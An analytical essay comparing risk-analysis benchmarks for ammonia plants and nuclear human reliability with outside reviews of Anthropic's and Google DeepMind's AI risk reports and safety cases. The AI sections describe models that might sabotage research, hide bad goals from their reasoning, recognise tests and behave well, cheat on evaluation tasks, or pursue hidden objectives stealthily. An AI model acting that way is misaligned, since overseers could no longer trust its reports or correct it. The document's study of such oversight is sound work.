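*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. Risø National Laboratory in Denmark and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) coordinated the project. Its seven teams came from regulators, consultancies, universities and research institutes in six countries.

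The teams assessed a real site that stores ammonia, a toxic gas, for a fertiliser factory. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a station for loading trucks. To hide the site's identity, the coordinators changed its surroundings. They also made the nearby population denser than it really was.

All the teams received the same documents, visited the site once and asked the staff questions. Each team then listed what could go wrong, using its own methods, and calculated how often accidents would happen and how far the gas would spread. In a later phase, they repeated some of the work with agreed inputs so that the coordinators could see which differences disappeared.

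The teams' lists of accidents differed in detail, but all of them included the most important ones. The teams also analysed a common set of accidents so that their results could be compared. One team counted the independent failures that would have to coincide, rather than estimating a frequency, so the comparisons of frequency cover at most six teams.

### Two descriptions of the same pipe

For the rupture of one 10-inch pipe, the estimates ran from 0.02 to 400 ruptures per million years. The teams' recorded inputs are enough to reconstruct two of the five estimates, using the formula:

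frequency = failures per metre per year × length × fraction of the year in use

| | Failure rate per metre | Length | Time in use | Ruptures per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate | 1 in 10 million per year | 100 metres | 20 hours a year | 0.023 |
| Higher estimate | 2 in 10 million per year | 900 metres | All year | 180 |

The second result is almost 8,000 times the first, mostly because the two teams disagreed about which pipe they were analysing. Time in use accounts for a factor of 438, length for a factor of 9, and the failure rate for only a factor of 2.

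The coordinators then told every team to assume 10 metres of pipe, in use for 8,000 hours a year. The two estimates became 0.9 and 1.8, differing only because the teams' failure rates differed by a factor of 2. A reviewer with both calculations could have found the cause of the disagreement in minutes. However, the coordinators set these values for the comparison, so the closer agreement doesn't show that the new estimates were more accurate.

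### The effect of sharing assumptions

Agreed inputs helped much less with some of the other accidents:

| Accident | Estimates per million years, own assumptions | Estimates per million years, shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of the 10-inch pipe | 0.02 to 400 (20,000-fold) | 0.8 to 4.6 (6-fold) |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 0.034 to 230 (6,800-fold) | 0.34 to 15 (44-fold) |
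| Major leak from the feed pipeline | 5 to 210 (42-fold) | 0.18 to 4.6 (26-fold) |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 4.1 to 5,800 (1,400-fold) | 13 to 8,000 (620-fold) |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 0.15 to 3,700 (25,000-fold) | 0.15 to 2,100 (14,000-fold) |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 0.0015 to 0.23 (150-fold) | 0.0015 to 4.7 (3,100-fold) |

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as mostly ten- to a hundredfold, with the truck unloading arm as the exception. In their own figures, though, the spread narrowed for seven of the eleven accidents they compared, stayed the same for one and widened for three. It widened for the truck's tank because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

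The high estimate for the truck unloading arm came from a team that split the accident into four causes, including a truck moving off by accident and a badly connected flange. The team could find general failure data only for the arm itself breaking. It guessed the figures for the other three causes, and those guesses accounted for most of its estimate. Without this team, the estimates would differ only fortyfold. The team may have counted real causes that the others left out, which is a reason to keep its estimate in the comparison.

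Teams could also use the same data differently. Two took their rupture frequency for the refrigerated tank from the same source, but one got 0.5 per million years and the other 0.01. They probably chose different entries because one had described the tank as having a protective outer shell and the other had described it as a full containment tank.

### Definitions and physics

The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. One measure was the distance at which the concentration would kill about 1% of people exposed for half an hour. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, their estimates ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres, mainly because the teams interpreted the phrase differently. Some assumed the tank vanished and released everything at once. Others assumed the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed part of the roof failed.

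For a ruptured tank on a ship, the same distance ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The main problem was incomplete knowledge of how much ammonia would evaporate when it hit the water, which the teams estimated at anywhere from 8% to 60%. They agreed far better where the physics was familiar. For leaks from pipes connected to the refrigerated tank, they used the same textbook equation, and their estimates of the release rate differed by a factor of about two or three.

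The coordinators rated each source of disagreement from one to five for its importance to the calculated risk. They gave the definition of the accident a five. Failure data for loading arms and pressurised tanks got a four, as did the choice between models for light, neutral and heavy gas. "Analyst conservatism" or judgement got a three. These ratings are opinions, and the coordinators did not measure each source's share of the disagreement. They could not isolate the effect of the frequency models because the models needed different inputs.

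### The earlier European exercises

The JRC had been running such exercises for nuclear plants since the 1980s. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four, on system reliability, common cause failures, human error and accident sequences. In the second, *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), ten teams studied a feedwater system at the Grohnde reactor in Germany.

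In an early exercise on system reliability, the error range that each team gave for its own result was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams, according to Lauridsen and colleagues. This matters to anyone who reads a single analysis, because an analyst who reports "between 1 and 5 per million years" may be describing only the uncertainty within their own model, while another competent analyst would have built a different model.

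The exercise on human error shows how much disagreement can survive when organisers fix nearly everything. Poucet (1988), in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*, puts the number of teams at fifteen, from eleven countries. Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, a review for the NRC, describe how the organisers tightened the task in three steps:

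1. The teams analysed a set of test and maintenance procedures in their own way. They divided the work so differently that nobody could usefully compare the results.
2. The organisers specified two errors to analyse and two main methods. The estimated probabilities still varied widely.
3. The organisers specified a single error, in which a worker fails to notice that a port on a valve has not closed, and supplied every step except the final number. The spread shrank, but considerable differences remained.

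Part of the remaining difference came from how teams used THERP, a method in which analysts look up error probabilities in tables. Some teams used different tables, and teams using the same table often chose different rows. A reviewer checking every lookup against the handbook could still have found each number copied correctly.

An earlier JRC exercise, in which eleven teams assessed an ammonia store, had a similar result. Teams that used the same general method still disagreed, largely because their input data and assumptions differed.

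### Predictions compared with what operators did

Boring and colleagues criticise the chemical exercises for comparing analysts only with each other, so nobody learned which team was closest to the truth. Human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task, is easier to test because crews can work through accidents on a simulator. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) covers two large studies that compared analysts' predictions with how crews performed on simulators.

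*Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) reports that 13 teams of analysts in the international study predicted how 14 crews would perform at a simulator in Halden, Norway. One of the simulated accidents was a ruptured steam generator tube, for which the NRC report covers nine operator actions. Only one method was used by more than one team, so the organisers could not easily tell whether a difference came from the method or from the analysts using it.

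*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) therefore assigned each of four methods to two or three teams, nine in all. It compared their predictions with the performance of four crews from a US plant. The people who summarised the predictions did not see the crews' results until they had finished. The teams disagreed significantly about the probability of every error, though less than in the international study. In most cases, they still gave lower error probabilities to the easier tasks.

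Some teams that used the same method reached similar probabilities for different reasons, which comparing the probabilities alone would not have revealed. For example, they disagreed about how much of the risk came from misunderstanding the accident and how much from carrying out the response badly. This difference matters for reducing the risk, because clearer alarms might help with the first problem and simpler procedures with the second.

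Better access to the plant did not remove the differences either. The analysts valued their visit and may have made better predictions because of it, but they formed different impressions from interviews with the plant's trainers. Testing four crews also reveals little about rare errors. If one crew in a hundred makes a certain mistake, there is only about a 4% chance that any of the four will make it.

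Two older tests that Boring and colleagues describe give a better idea of accuracy. Barry Kirwan, a human reliability researcher, gave 30 analysts descriptions of 30 tasks, almost all of which had error rates recorded at plants or on simulators. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the recorded rate, but the analysts were poor judges of their own accuracy. Most of the tasks were maintenance work, where error rates are probably easier to predict than in accident diagnosis.

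In the other test, 48 people ran a simulated factory and made an error 2.9% of the time. One method predicted a similar rate, 3.7%. But the judges who supplied its inputs had expected the number of tasks to matter most, when motivation and the amount of information had larger effects. This shows that an estimate can be close even when the judgments behind it are wrong, though it is weak evidence against the method because the judges were not experts.

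### Agreement through a shared input

Once the ASSURANCE teams had common assumptions, three of them gave the same frequency for a major leak from the feed pipeline, 0.9 per million years. All three had used a failure rate of about 1 in 10 million per metre per year, which gives that result for 10 metres of pipe in use for 8,000 hours a year. An error in that rate would affect all three estimates, as with shared inputs in structural checks. The project's list of data sources has only 18 entries, three of them from the 1970s, so analysts who never speak to each other may still rely on the same old figures. Agreement is better evidence when the teams used different failure data and different models.

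Disagreement is also hard to interpret when estimates normally vary widely. A twofold difference would have been alarming in the stress calculations for San Onofre, but a serious mistake could make two estimates of how often an unloading arm will fail differ twofold, and nobody would notice. A second estimate of failure frequency is most useful for revealing differences in assumptions. Lauridsen and colleagues recommend that analysts report their assumptions clearly so that the authorities can trace and evaluate them, although they admit that a complete list is hard to produce.

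### Different estimates and the same decision

The people who commission a risk analysis often only need to know whether the risk is above or below a limit. Analysts can agree on this even when their estimates of the risk differ.

Suppose a planner is considering a house near a new chemical plant, and the limit is a 1 in a million chance per year that an accident kills someone living there. This was the Dutch limit for new plants at the time of ASSURANCE. Two analysts make separate estimates for three possible sites:

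| Site | First estimate, per million years | Second estimate, per million years | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the plant | 0.05 | 0.5 | Both analyses allow the house |
| Closer | 0.3 | 3 | One allows it and the other does not |
| In between | 0.9 | 1.1 | One allows it and the other does not |

The planner can rely on the answer at the first site even though the estimates differ tenfold, but not at the last site, where the estimates are almost identical.

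The same reasoning helps when there is only one analysis. If its estimate is *x* and another competent analyst might get a result up to *k* times higher or lower, that analyst would reach the same decision when *k* × *x* is below the limit or *x* ÷ *k* is above it. For example, with a *k* of 10 and a limit of 1 per million years, a second analyst would reach the same decision if the estimate is below 0.1 or above 10, but might decide differently if it is between those values. The value of *k* should come from benchmark exercises, since analysts' own error ranges have proved too narrow.

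In one ASSURANCE calculation, teams estimated how many people an accident might kill at a frequency of once in 100,000 years. Their estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths. The Dutch criterion allowed 10, so every team that made the calculation put the plant above the limit. This agreement was easy to reach because the population around the site was exaggerated.

The teams agreed much more closely on the distance from the plant at which the yearly risk of death fell to 1 in a million. The five comparable results ranged from an average of 820 metres to 1,676 metres, a factor of about two. But a planner considering houses 1,200 metres away would still have refused them based on two teams' results and allowed them based on the other three.

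Analysts may do better when a decision depends on a comparison instead of a limit, for example when deciding which hazard to deal with first or whether a change makes an accident more likely. The ASSURANCE teams that estimated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely, even though their numbers were far apart. An analyst who applies one method to a plant before and after a change will also make many of the same errors both times, and these partly cancel unless the change affects something the analyst has wrong. For instance, an analyst who has never considered trucks driving off while still connected will see no difference between a plant that receives ten deliveries a year and one that receives a hundred.

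## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and METR's reviews

In the European ammonia exercise, every team produced its own estimate. Outside review of AI models has mostly involved less work. A company writes down why it thinks a risk is low, and an outside organisation reads the argument and asks questions.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several risk reports. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed parts of them. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage. Its reviews apply the "another knowledgeable reviewer" test from nuclear safety unusually directly, because METR records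 whether it agrees with a conclusion separately from whether the reasoning supports it.

### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic's first report, from the summer of 2025, covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that help cause a later catastrophe. For example, a model might tamper with safety research or hide a weakness in code for a later model to exploit. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It judged the risk very low but not negligible.

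In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers rated each major claim in three ways:

- Adequacy of information: had Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, and could a little more information easily have settled the open points?
- Analytical rigour: did the reasoning support the claim?
- Agreement: did METR think the claim had strong support, whether from the report or from other sources?

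METR agreed with the conclusion and found that the report's evidence, taken together, was rigorous enough to support it. Its main reservation was about the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Anthropic expected a model with bad motives to show some sign of them there, but METR thought a model could learn such motives in training without ever putting them into words.

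That made it important to know how Anthropic had trained the model. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that it had applied no such penalty directly to the chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have found this by reading the report carefully, because only Anthropic had the training records.

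METR tried to test the other answers by asking Anthropic to let employees see them and by seeking interviews with employees who had not yet seen them. By publication it had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing behind its models had grown. Some of METR's agreement therefore depended on trusting Anthropic.

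### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic again judged sabotage risk to be very low but not negligible, this time for a newer model. METR agreed again in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, but called several of the supporting claims weak.

One weakness was in Anthropic's tests for dangerous goals, which put Claude Opus 4.6 into simulated situations, including some designed to tempt a misbehaving model. A model that recognises a test can behave well during it, and METR wanted to know how often Opus 4.6 recognised one and what difference that made. METR also counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR rated itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad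 goals from Anthropic's tests.

METR also thought Anthropic had offered very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do unaided. The main evidence was a small survey of staff, which METR focused on in its next review.

METR could still accept the conclusion because Anthropic had analysed eight routes from sabotage to catastrophe, and in METR's view the weak tests undermined the argument for only three of them. The public had also already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. This evidence was not part of Anthropic's argument, but METR (2026) wrote in a summary that it would have been less confident without it.

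A few weeks without a known incident are modest evidence about sabotage. They make it less likely that the model misbehaves often, but a model waiting for a rare and valuable opportunity would have looked the same. Anthropic also did not have this evidence when it had to decide whether to release the model.

The public cannot follow every step of METR's review either. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted and asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers led it to drop an objection. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research. METR asked why, and Anthropic's private explanation satisfied it. Readers cannot check whether the explanation justified dropping the objection, because they don't know what it was.

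In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught.

### The argument about automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. A section of about five pages discusses AI models that automate research and development. Anthropic is concerned that very fast technical progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries, that models with dangerous goals could exploit new technology, and that AI that speeds up AI research could bring many other risks sooner.

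The argument that the risk was very low went roughly as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI research.
2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, and it serves as an early indicator for other important fields.
3. Opus 4.6 is therefore not close to fully automating research in any of these fields.
4. A model without that ability poses very little risk of this kind.

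Most of the evidence was about the first step, which Anthropic's automated tests could no longer settle. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, too high to rule out that it was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, because Anthropic had chosen 0.6 as the cutoff. Anthropic also estimated that its models were improving at a relatively steady pace, but it had low confidence in this estimate.

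The argument therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (software that lets the model plan, run programs and check its work). According to the risk report, none of the 16 put the probability above 50%, which was the threshold. The staff said the model could not manage itself through ambiguous week-long tasks and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

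This was far from a restatement, and METR could identify the points on which it disagreed.

### METR's objections to the survey

METR published its objections in May in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most damaging was that the lowest answer people could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been the same as if they had all put it at 1%, but few people would call the risk very low at 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

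Five of the 16 respondents had first answered differently. Three had said that a drop-in replacement was likely within three months, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic disclosed this in its system card, the technical document it publishes with each model, but not in the risk report's account of the survey. It had contacted the five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

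METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had seen only summaries of these conversations, but they gave it no reason to think the pressure had been strong, and it rated the issue minor. Anthropic also followed up only on answers that implied a higher risk, so the follow-ups would not have caught anyone who misread the question and understated the risk.

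The count also contained an error, which METR (2026) described as counting a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, and Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. By METR's more accurate count, 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

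METR had made the same mistake in its March review, writing that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It was presumably relying on Anthropic's account. The error became apparent only when METR obtained more detail about the follow-up.

The wording of the survey may also have encouraged low answers. Its title referred to "ASL 4", a level in Anthropic's safety policy for more capable models, and according to the introduction, staff's answers were a main input into ruling that level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and all had said no from the start, up to 17% of the staff could have held the opposite view (at the 95% confidence level).

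METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects software developers' productivity, because it had run randomised trials on the question. It was especially doubtful about estimates of what a model could do with better tools when the respondents had spent little time with the model. A larger sample would not have solved this problem, since it would not correct errors that most respondents share.

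### Steps beyond the survey

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. METR objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. If AI models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the direction, progress might become fast enough to cause the harms Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover AI that can automate the work of leading research teams or "otherwise dramatically accelerate" it. But the survey asked about replacing a junior researcher, and the only evidence on acceleration was the estimate in which Anthropic had low confidence.

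METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but found no explicit argument for it in the report. Anthropic could have made one by comparing AI models with human experts in several fields, for example. METR did not examine the claim in depth because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic treated the model's limited capabilities as sufficient reason to omit a separate analysis of how people were using it, and promised a more comprehensive report if it became less confident in those limits. It might argue that five pages were enough for a low risk, and nuclear guidance does allow less analysis when the risk is lower. But Anthropic used the survey both as the main evidence that the risk was low and as the reason for not looking further, which is the same mistake an engineer makes by screening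 out a replacement pump on weak evidence.

### Agreement with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it found the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Anthropic's private material included examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made and the model's results on a general index of capabilities. METR said this material made it more likely that the risk was low, but METR also needed evidence from outside the company. It had tested the model itself, and the public had by then used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science.

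This puts Anthropic's argument at the top right of the table in the first section, with the notes whose conclusion is right but whose record does not support it. METR could tell from the report that the record did not support the conclusion. To judge whether the conclusion was right, it had to use its own tests and the history of the model's use, and it could still be wrong. The justification failed under the nuclear wording, because a knowledgeable reviewer who had seen more than the written record could not draw the same conclusion from that record.

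Months of public use are better evidence on this question than on sabotage. Many people would like to automate research, and it would be hard for everyone who succeeded to keep it secret. But this evidence, like the failed tubes at San Onofre, came after the decision. A regulator deciding in February whether Anthropic could release Opus 4.6 would have had only the survey and the report's other evidence, and by METR's account that would not have been enough.

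The first three reviews compare as follows:

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic's conclusion | Very low but not negligible | Very low but not negligible | Very low |
| Did METR agree? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| METR's view of the report's evidence | Enough, in total, to support the conclusion | Several subclaims weak | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
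| Publication terms | A check for confidential information | Redactions and a general veto | Redactions and a general veto |

The evidence looks weaker with each review, though the reviews cover different subjects. One likely reason is that the models had improved. Showing that a model cannot do a researcher's job is easy when it fails the tests, but Opus 4.6 was passing them.

METR's ratings do not show this decline very clearly. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR agreed with the conclusion for its own reasons, so no defect in the survey could be critical. METR acknowledged that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. The "adequacy of information" rating can also mislead, because it covers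 how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence, not how much the evidence proved. In the updated version of the May review, METR rated the information "sufficient" but said in the text that the evidence was inadequate.

### The correction and the veto

Anthropic gave METR a non-public supplement on 6 March 2026. It contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of AI research, the survey questions and details of the follow-up. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April.

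The original version of METR's review assessed the risk report as it stood. For the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would state that one respondent had never directly answered the question, and would describe the improvements in scaffolding as "modest", because the survey had asked only about modest ones. On that basis, METR removed one significant and one minor issue. Its objections to the range of answers and to the reasoning all remained, because the corrections would change only how the report described the survey.

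METR recommended that people read the original version. This was sensible, because a reader who saw only a corrected report and an updated review would not know that Anthropic had miscounted or that an outside reviewer had noticed.

Seven weeks is a long time to spend on five pages compared with the two or three days an NRC inspector had for the San Onofre evaluation. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

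Both 2026 reviews went through a publication check under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could say publicly if it had. Anthropic redacted nothing from the May review, and METR reworded one minor issue in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. But Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of either review. METR attributed this to the process still being a pilot, and said it wanted future checks to cover only redactions.

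The veto made METR less independent than one would expect from its funding. Anthropic decided what METR could see and whether anyone else could read its review. When a company can block a review, a favourable one is weaker evidence, because an unfavourable one might never have appeared. This concern is reduced because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never came out, and because METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in the reviews that did appear.

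### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, and disclosed a newer internal model that it did not plan to release.

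The Next Web thought another disclosure more serious. The filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had been off in contractors' conversations with the models for 11 months, until April 2026. Anthropic's February report had listed these filters among the protections on its most capable models, together with vetting for any users it exempted. METR had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and even if it had, it could not have discovered the gap without records of where the filters were running.

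METR has reviewed two sections of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic again had a veto, although it made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, much as it had in May.

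Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced different terms for future work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR can also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews and still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

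METR's most thorough work on Anthropic so far came out on 5 November, under an arrangement that predated the new terms. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to make its own estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This was much closer to an independent analysis than the earlier reviews, although the data still came from Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

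Human researchers were still in charge, and much of the speed-up came from using AI models as assistants. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking a similar possibility, that research could accelerate a great deal without full automation. The finding shows that this missing step in Anthropic's argument mattered, although it concerns newer models and so does not show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6. Staff who used the most capable internal model also reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so METR's doubts about such self-reports apply to it too.

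With this fuller access, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but, unlike Anthropic, thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR's Ajeya Cotra went further. On her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" seems to have been crossed (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The word "dramatic" is as open to interpretation as "more than minimal" in the nuclear rule.

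Outsiders can check much less of this work than they could of the May review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the argument depends on hidden material, but they must trust METR's account of what that material shows.

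Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied the same day. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also promised to publish Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. The safety argument is serious, because publishing these details could add to the danger in a way that publishing a nuclear plant's pump calculations would not. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot judge how much of it had to stay secret for safety reasons.

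## Google DeepMind's published safety case and its review by outsiders

METR saw private material when it reviewed Anthropic's reports, but Anthropic could veto what METR published. In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case that anyone could review. A group of outsiders reviewed it in 2026, using almost entirely public documents, and had to fill in several parts of the case themselves before they could assess it.

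### The argument from inability

Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind wrote the case about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most advanced model, could not cause severe harm even if it had such goals. They did not argue that it had none, which would have been very hard to prove.

The argument concerns two abilities. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. The case has two branches:

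1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both statements are true, so any doubt about either one makes the conclusion less certain. A reader who thinks there is a 20% chance that the first is wrong can't be more than 80% sure of the conclusion based on this argument alone, however good the evidence for the second.

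For the first branch, DeepMind relied on published papers and its own analysis of how a model might do harm. It also compared AI models with employees, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

The second branch relies on tests of situational awareness and stealth. In one of the eleven situational awareness tasks, the model has to write a long answer, but its own settings limit the length, so it can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing it. In the five stealth tasks, the model has to pursue a hidden objective without raising suspicion, and the researchers compare its scores with those of people.

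According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the model solved two of the eleven situational awareness tasks and two of the five stealth tasks. It failed all 50 attempts at eight of the situational awareness tasks. Its two highest success rates on the stealth tasks were about 45% and 35%, similar to human performance. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the level at which it might significantly undermine human control.

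### The reviewers and their method

Barrett and colleagues (2026) report on the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft.

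They used a method from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Like ONR, it divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence, but it is stricter about how these connect. Authors build the argument from five standard kinds of step. Each step should be deductive as far as possible, so that a claim must be true if the statements supporting it are true. The goal is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

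Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a paper on documenting defeaters, lists wrong assumptions, incomplete evidence and unforeseen interactions among their sources. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. If the replacement cooling pump lost flow in a test at 5.2 metres of inlet pressure, that would rebut the claim that it is suitable. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If the manufacturer had tested a different version of the pump, the pump might still be suitable, but the test would no longer be a reason to think so.

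The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' confirmation bias. Each read the case alone before discussing it with the others. Robin Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, co-wrote the paper, so its favourable assessment of the method is not independent evidence that the method works.

### What the record left open

Before they could assess the argument, the reviewers had to settle what it was about:

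| Question | What they found in DeepMind's documents | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| What decision did the case support? | Conflicting signs about whether it was research or part of a deployment decision | Judged it by the standards for a deployment decision |
| What is "severe harm"? | A related paper that described significant harm to humanity and left the threshold to society | Set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident |
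| What system does the case cover? | No statement of whether it includes tools, memory and safeguards as well as the model | Drew up a description of a system with 11 components |
| Where would people use it? | "Internal deployment", without details | Considered both DeepMind alone and all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| How strong does the evidence need to be? | No analysis | Decided that the possible harm called for very strong evidence |

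DeepMind also worded its top claim more broadly than its argument. In the diagram of the case, the claim is that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, while most of the text is about harm through scheming. Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent all severe harm. They still recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments about harm by other means.

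The reviewers filled these gaps themselves, so they were assessing a case that they had partly completed. Another team might have assumed a smaller deployment or a higher threshold for harm and reached a milder verdict, just as two teams in the European ammonia exercise got very different results because they assumed different pipes. Filling the gaps also took time, and the reviewers say that with closer contact with DeepMind they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

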